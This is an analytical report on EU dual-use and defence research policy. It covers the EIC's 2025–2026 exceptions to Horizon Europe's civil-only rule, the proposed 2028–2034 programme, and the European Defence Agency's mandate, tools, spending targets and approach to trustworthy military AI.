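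Critics also fear that international cooperation will suffer, because defence funders usually restrict foreign participation, whereas Horizon Europe is open to many countries outside the EU. The Commission replied in the White Paper that stricter rules would apply only to specific dual-use activities and that the rest of the programme would stay largely open. Officials would then have to identify which activities are dual-use, which depends on how the term is defined. In *Horizon Europe 2028-2034*, the European University Association (EUA) raised this problem with the Commission's plans for 2028, saying that their approach to dual-use research was unclear.

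### The exception of December 2025

The EU introduced an exception without waiting for the next programme. Parliament approved it on 16 December 2025 by 519 votes to 119, with 25 abstentions (European Parliament, *Incentivising defence-related investments in the EU budget*, 2025). The exception is part of Regulation 2025/2653, which also made AI gigafactories eligible for more EU funding, and has applied since 23 December.

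The European Parliament and Council left Article 7(1) unchanged but added two exceptions to the rules of the EIC Accelerator. Its regular grants and investments may now cover potential dual-use applications "while advancing civilian application use". Its scale-up scheme, which invests in companies that cannot get enough money from banks, may also support critical defence technologies. For these technologies, companies need to foster dual-use innovation only "where appropriate", so the scheme can invest in a purely military product.

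The rest of Horizon Europe stays civil until the programme ends in 2027. This includes European Research Council grants for individual scientists, joint projects between universities and companies, and the EIC's schemes for earlier-stage research.

The lawmakers justified the exception by citing the threat to Europe and the trouble small defence companies have in raising money. The EDF did not offer direct equity, and the lawmakers considered existing programmes too small, slow and inflexible. They required the Commission to monitor its use of the exception, and stated that the exception would not prejudge the talks on the next programme. That statement is legally correct, but a funding scheme is usually harder to close once companies rely on it.

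### The EIC's 2026 calls

Companies had to wait another six months, until the Commission amended the EIC's work programme on 17 June 2026. The European Innovation Council (2026) announced that start-ups and small firms with dual-use products can now apply for grants of up to €2.5 million and equity of up to €30 million. The equity limit depends on the call. *Dual-use and defence technologies*, a guide for applicants, gives a maximum of €10 million for the Accelerator's regular call and a range of €10–30 million for its scale-up call, STEP Scale Up.

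The EIC also launched a €100 million call for defence companies that want to grow. It presents this as the first direct equity investment in defence companies by any EU funding programme. The sum is only about 0.1% of Horizon Europe's seven-year budget, so little money has been diverted so far.

| | Dual-use support | Defence scale-up call |
|---|---|---|
| Market | Credible demand from civil and defence customers | Mainly defence |
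| Funding | Grants up to €2.5 million, equity up to €30 million | Equity only, €10–30 million |
| Location | EU or a country associated to Horizon Europe, though individual calls may be narrower | EU, Ukraine, or an associated country in the European Economic Area |
| Foreign control | Allowed unless a call excludes it | Excluded unless the company provides government-approved guarantees |

Swiss companies can apply for dual-use support but not to the defence call, according to Euresearch's *EIC Opens to Dual-Use and Defence Technologies*. The Commission's promise to keep the programme largely open has therefore held so far for dual-use projects but not for defence, where the critics were right.

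The defence call covers 11 areas, one of which includes AI for command and control. Applicants must respect international humanitarian law, and AI functions in a weapon must not remove the possibility of "meaningful human control". This requirement is a condition of funding and is more specific than the Action Plan's general principles for AI. The European Innovation Council does not explain in its FAQs how much control is meaningful, which is the difficult part. For example, a soldier who has two seconds to approve each target arguably has only nominal control.

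The call closed on 28 October 2026, and the EIC expects to select three to ten companies, with results in early 2027. It is too early to say whether the investments will help companies that private investors would have turned down.

### A start-up that sells to farms and armies

An imaginary start-up with 15 employees in Spain develops software that recognises objects in drone images. Farmers could use it to find diseased plants, and an army could use it to find vehicles. The two versions share most of their code but need different training images and tests.

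| What the company wants to fund | Before the exception | Since mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The farm version | EIC Accelerator | EIC Accelerator |
| One product for both markets | No place in the Accelerator | EIC Accelerator, with evidence of demand in both |
| The army version alone | EDF, usually in a consortium | EDF, or the defence call if the company is raising a very large sum |
| Collaborative research with a university, including army use | Not eligible under Horizon Europe | Still not eligible under Horizon Europe |

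Before the change, the company could apply to the Accelerator only if it presented itself as an agricultural business. A plan to sell to the army would have made the proposal ineligible, even if the business needed military sales to be viable. The company could apply to the EDF for the army version, but the fund's collaborative projects require at least three organisations from three different countries. A company of 15 people would have had to find partners abroad and perhaps keep two sets of accounts for largely the same software.

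A company can now describe both its civilian and military markets in one application to the European Innovation Council (EIC) Accelerator. The army has to be a credible customer, and a letter from a defence ministry or a planned trial with a military unit would help to show this. Interest from border guards would not be enough, because the EIC counts them as civilian. Including a military market would not earn the proposal extra points.

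The defence call is probably out of reach for smaller firms. It supports funding rounds of roughly €50–150 million, and one qualified investor must already have promised at least 20% of the total. In the EIC's example, a drone company that needs €100 million has a promise of €20 million from a venture capital fund, receives €20 million from the EIC and finds the other €60 million elsewhere. A company that can raise €80 million from other sources has already overcome much of the difficulty that smaller firms complain about.

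The exception removes an obstacle for this start-up but does not give the company a military customer. If no defence ministry buys the software, the company will have used a dual-use grant to build a product that only farmers use.

### The programme for 2028–2034

In July 2025, the Commission proposed a successor programme, also called Horizon Europe, with a budget of €175 billion. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) drops the civil-only clause, allows the programme to support dual-use actions, and places defence research under a new European Competitiveness Fund. Zaharieva described the result as "dual use by default", which goes further than any of the three options of 2024. The second option would have opened only selected parts of the programme to dual use, and the Commission had more recently suggested exempting only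 the EIC from the civil-only rule.

Research ministers accepted the principle of dual-use projects in Horizon Europe on 30 September 2025 but wanted limits and conditions, according to Agence Europe's *European ministers in favour of implementing dual-use projects in Horizon Europe programme*. Two weeks later, members of the European Parliament raised concerns about dual-use research when Zaharieva presented the proposal to them.

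The member states agreed on most of their position on 26 June 2026. The EUA (2026) sees several improvements on the Commission's text but still has concerns about the programme's governance and openness. All the amounts in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) depend on separate talks about the EU's long-term budget.

Parliament's industry and research committee adopted its own position on 10 November by 67 votes to one, with 18 abstentions. It wants to raise the budget to €200 billion and protect the independence of the EIC and the European Research Council, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026). On the same day, it backed a programme for defence research within the Competitiveness Fund, which would keep military research separate even with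 a more open Horizon Europe. The Brussels Times' *MEPs back €30b budget increase* (2026) lists the programme's three parts as early-stage research, finance for defence start-ups and collaborative applied research.

Parliament and the Council can begin negotiating the new Horizon Europe once the full Parliament has approved the committee's mandate and the member states have agreed on theirs, including the overall level of funding.

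## The European Defence Agency's part

The European Defence Agency (EDA), founded in 2004, helps the defence ministries of all 27 member states cooperate. These ministries are the possible buyers of dual-use technology. In the 2021 Action Plan, the Commission promised only to take the agency's work into account. In the Roadmap a year later, it called the agency a "core partner" for cross-border innovation networks and planned to set up a defence innovation scheme with it.

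### Mandate and budget

The EDA's tasks come from Article 42(3) of the Treaty on European Union. The agency identifies what armed forces need, promotes ways to meet those needs, helps to strengthen the defence industry and takes part in shaping a European armaments policy. It also helps the Council to judge whether military capabilities are improving. The article does not allow it to require defence ministries to buy equipment or to pay for research.

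Defence ministers control the European Defence Agency through its steering board. The agency's head is the EU's foreign policy chief, currently Kaja Kallas, who is also a vice-president of the Commission. In May 2024 the ministers raised the number of core tasks from three to five. The agency's *Annual Report 2024* lists them as identifying shared priorities, encouraging joint research and innovation, developing capabilities together, facilitating joint purchases, and representing the ministries in EU policymaking. Member states choose which projects to join and pay for. Sixteen, for example, signed up to ICARO, a €63 million research programme on materials.

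The EDA had a budget of €371.9 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), but about two-thirds of this was for specific projects. The general budget was €56.7 million, and the agency had 212 staff. The European Commission's *Commission to invest €1.07 billion in 57 defence projects* (2026) gives the latest EDF budget for 2021–2027 as €7.3 billion, slightly less than before. That is roughly €1 billion a year, or 18 times the EDA's general budget.

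The agency can also buy equipment for ministries that ask it to. In 2025 it was handling joint orders for artillery ammunition worth more than €375 million. But it buys only off-the-shelf products, so its purchasing is little help to a start-up with a prototype, which needs its first customer before production begins.

### Planning tools and the Observatory

The EDA's planning starts from 22 military priorities, which the ministers agreed in 2023. Three tools connect priorities of this kind with research and industry:

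- The Overarching Strategic Research Agenda links military needs to research topics on which member states could work together. The EDA updated it in 2025.
- Technology Building Blocks are the units of that agenda. Each covers one area of technology and the research it still requires. They come from the EDA's 15 research groups, which bring together national experts, companies and universities. The group on simulation recently added swarms and quantum-based simulation to its blocks.
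- Key Strategic Activities concern supply. They identify the technologies, skills and manufacturing capacity that Europe has to keep if it wants to avoid depending on others.

Suppose several armies want drones that can stay in formation when an enemy jams satellite navigation. The research agenda would link this need to research on navigation and swarming. A building block might describe the software still needed to coordinate the drones without a central controller. The work on Key Strategic Activities would cover whether European companies can make the sensors.

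The question about sensors overlaps with the Observatory's first criterion, strategic dependency. In the Roadmap, the European Commission therefore listed all three tools among the initiatives that the Observatory should consider to avoid duplication. Later that year, the Commission wrote that the EDA had made an "essential contribution" on defence and that its involvement "can be further strengthened". It did not explain what the agency had supplied or what was missing. Because the Observatory's reports are classified, outsiders cannot trace the EDA's influence on them.

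The Commission's technology roadmaps each start with a critical technology, whereas the EDA has its own set, one for each military priority. Experts from the member states had drawn up 17 of the EDA roadmaps by the end of 2025, with steps for the short, medium and long term. The two sets could complement each other well, but only if the people writing them coordinate.

### The Hub for EU Defence Innovation and EUDIS

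In the Roadmap, the Commission proposed to stimulate innovation in industry while the EDA connected member states' efforts. The EDA does this through its Hub for EU Defence Innovation, which it set up in 2022. The Commission's measures are part of EUDIS.

| | EUDIS | The Hub |
|---|---|---|
| Run by | Commission | EDA |
| Mainly serves | Start-ups, small firms and other newcomers to defence | Defence ministries and armed forces |
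| Money | Nearly €2 billion for 2021–2027, of which €1.46 billion comes from the EDF | Small EDA projects |
| Main tools | Grants, equity, business coaching, hackathons, contact with investors | Field experiments, proofs of concept, innovation events |

EUDIS's 2023 calls were worth €224 million, and the European Commission reported that applications to the calls for small firms and disruptive technologies had more than doubled in a year. The scheme also includes an equity facility, for which the Commission set aside €100 million from the EDF, hoping to attract more than €400 million from other investors. These figures measure demand for funding and give little indication of how much of the technology armed forces have adopted.

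The Hub's results are smaller but closer to military use. Its first full-scale experiment tested autonomous systems for logistics at two Italian Army test sites near Rome. Companies provided the test platforms under seven contracts, and 108 experts from 22 countries, including Ukraine, took part. The campaign ended in July 2025 with a guide that ministries can use when they buy such systems, though it does not oblige them to buy any.

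The Hub has also tried out AI with military users. In 2024 it worked on adding AI to wargames about air and missile defence, and in 2025 it tested decision-support software in the same field. The European Defence Agency presents this work as preparation for further experiments and has not reported how well the software performed.

The division of work is less clear in practice, because the Commission now pays the EDA to manage some of the EDF's projects. The agency took on 24 projects from the 2021 to 2023 calls. By the end of 2025 it had 42, worth over €300 million, most of them led by small firms, research organisations and other newcomers. A framework agreement of June 2025 made the arrangement more predictable. It lets the EDA introduce these companies to its military experts, but it also makes the agency partly a manager of the Commission's money.

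### Civil results, finance and standards

The Commission and the EDA scan the results of civil research programmes for possible defence uses. For example, under the civil-only rule, a Horizon Europe project on finding cracks in wind turbines could not include work on warships. Once the project had ended, however, EDA experts could point out that the same method might work on a ship's hull. A defence company could then apply to the EDF for funding to adapt the method.

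In its 2024 White Paper, the European Commission called the EDF's spin-in calls, which fund this kind of adaptation, "highly successful". It also announced that a Defence Innovation Task Force with the EDA would focus on bringing civil innovation into defence. Scanning civil results for defence uses is a sensible idea, but neither the Commission nor the EDA appears to have published how many results they have examined or how many led to a defence project, so the yield is unknown.

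One example of technology that serves both the civil and defence sectors comes from the Greek company FEAC Engineering, a winner of the EDA's 2024 innovation prize. It makes digital models of harbours, pipelines and offshore wind turbines to predict when they will need maintenance and to detect threats. The prize was worth €30,000 and provided helpful publicity, but it did not include a contract.

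The EDA also advises the European Investment Bank, which widened its support for dual-use projects in May 2024. Under an agreement signed that October, the agency assesses how projects relate to military needs. In 2025 it advised on projects seeking up to €700 million. This advice could matter more to a growing company than a prize or a small grant, although the bank makes the lending decisions.

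The EDA's contribution is easier to see in standards. Common standards allow armed forces to use civil components and exchange equipment with one another. The EDA runs EDSTAR, a database of defence standards where the Commission encourages EDF participants to publish their results. The agency also supports a forum of national authorities that writes common airworthiness rules for military aircraft. The forum finalised nine documents in 2024 and has since begun work on rules for drones. Ten EU countries and Norway are developing standards for 3D-printed spare parts, so that one army can print a part that another has designed.

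### Research spending and the 2% target

In November 2007 the ministers on the EDA's steering board set a target of spending 2% of defence budgets on research and technology (R&T). R&T is the part of research and development (R&D) that covers basic and applied research and the demonstration of new technologies. R&D also includes developing specific equipment. Official documents do not always distinguish between the two terms.

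| Source | Amount and label | Share of defence spending | Comparable with the 2% target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadmap, 2022 | €2.5 billion, "defence innovation" | 1.2% | Yes, it appears to be R&T |
| Strategic Compass report, for 2023 | No amount, "research and development" | 1.4% | Yes, despite the label |
| EDA, for 2025 | €6.5 billion, R&T | 1.6% | Yes |
| EDA, for 2025 | €17 billion, R&D | 4.0% | No |

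The second row comes from the European External Action Service's *Annual Progress Report on the Implementation of the Strategic Compass* (2025). The report puts total R&D at €11 billion out of €279 billion, which is almost 4%, so the 1.4% must refer to R&T.

Based on the latest figures in the European Defence Agency's *Defence Data 2025-2026* (2026), the share of defence spending that goes to research and technology has risen from 1.2% to 1.6% since the Roadmap, on a like-for-like basis. Member states would have had to spend about €1.9 billion more on research and technology in 2025 to reach 2%. The real gap may be smaller, because several large spenders did not provide data and countries count research differently.

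R&T spending grew by 20% in real terms in 2025, but total defence spending grew just as fast, so R&T's share of the total did not change. Ministries are using most of their new investment money to buy equipment, which is understandable given the war in Ukraine and empty stocks, but it leaves the share about as far from the target as in 2024.

Current and planned projects in the EDA's own research portfolio were worth €788 million at the end of 2025, up from €681 million a year earlier. However, €490 million of this was still under negotiation, and the value of current projects had fallen from €371 million to €298 million. The portfolio could still grow if the ministries sign most of the new projects.

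### Trustworthy AI and the AI Act

The European Defence Agency (EDA) has had an action plan on AI since 2020. It covers a common vocabulary, shared data, trustworthiness and standards. A working group of 70 experts studied trustworthiness and standards and set out its findings in a white paper, *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*. The EDA dates the paper to the end of 2024, and the public version followed in May 2025. The agency is using the paper to prepare a second action plan.

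Its subject is how armed forces can establish that an AI system is trustworthy, and which standards would help. The EDA returned to this subject in November 2025, at a meeting in Tallinn of its network on autonomous systems, which has more than 1,200 members. Participants stressed the need for secure, high-quality datasets, standard training methods and thorough testing. The Commission had also identified gaps in data and testing in its 2022 case study, so its civil servants and the military experts seem to agree on at least part of the problem.

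The white paper has no legal force. Each ministry still decides which AI systems to buy, how to test them and how much control a soldier must have over them.

EU law does not settle these questions either. Article 2(3) of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, excludes systems that companies sell, or that anyone uses, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The word "exclusively" is important for dual-use technology. Take software that recognises people in drone images:

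- If the developer sells it only to armies, the Act does not apply.
- If the developer sells it only to border guards, the Act applies, and the software would probably count as high-risk, which brings duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight.
- If the developer sells one product to both, it has to comply with the Act. The army's own use of the software remains outside the Act.
- If an army passes its version on to the police, the software comes under the Act from then on.

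A dual-use system may therefore reach an army with more documentation than a purely military one, even if the military system is more dangerous. Funding conditions narrow this gap slightly. The EIC's defence call, for example, requires meaningful human control over AI in weapons, but this requirement applies only to the companies that receive the money.

### Commission money and ministry control

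The European Commission's claim to lead defence innovation rests largely on its budget. In the Roadmap, the Commission gave itself the "central role" in stimulating innovation in the defence industry, citing its experience of managing EU funds. It can pay companies directly and require them to work across borders. Andrius Kubilius, the commissioner for defence and space, went further at the EDA's conference in January 2025, calling for a more ambitious and coordinated European approach to defence production and procurement. He cited Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, as a model.

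EDA officials treat the defence ministries as customers. Maria Peteinoudi, a policy officer at the agency, writes in its latest annual report that "keeping Member States firmly in the driving seat has never been more important" as EU initiatives multiply. Conor Kirwan, who works on the 22 military priorities, argues that all the new initiatives should relate to those priorities. The concern is reasonable, since a project can meet every condition of a Commission grant and still produce something that no army has asked for.

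But control by the ministries has not led to much joint spending. In the latest European Defence Agency figures, only nine member states reported spending on collaborative R&T, and the total remains below the agreed benchmark of 20%. The agency also finds that national approaches still dominate the development of military equipment. If the EDA led defence innovation under its present rules, the projects might suit armed forces better, but there could be fewer of them.

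The existing division of work is therefore easier to defend than either extreme. The Commission supplies most of the money and the EDA brings in the military users. Ministries also have to help pay for the EDF's development projects, which gives them a reason to back only those they expect to need. The arrangement is weakest later, when a ministry decides whether to buy the result.

The EDA has recently taken on more work at this later stage. In 2025 it launched an online platform where governments look for partners. Within five months, 340 users from 26 member states and seven partner countries had posted more than 400 projects and over 50 military needs. The platform became permanent in 2026, according to the European Defence Agency (2026). The agency also prepared a plan for buying loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area before striking a target. Under the plan,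 16 member states can begin purchases based on their own needs.

EU leaders have called for a stronger EDA but have not given it power over national budgets. They have asked it to prepare an annual report on defence readiness, with support from Kallas and the Commission. This may be its most delicate new task, because the agency will have to report on the progress of the ministries that control it.
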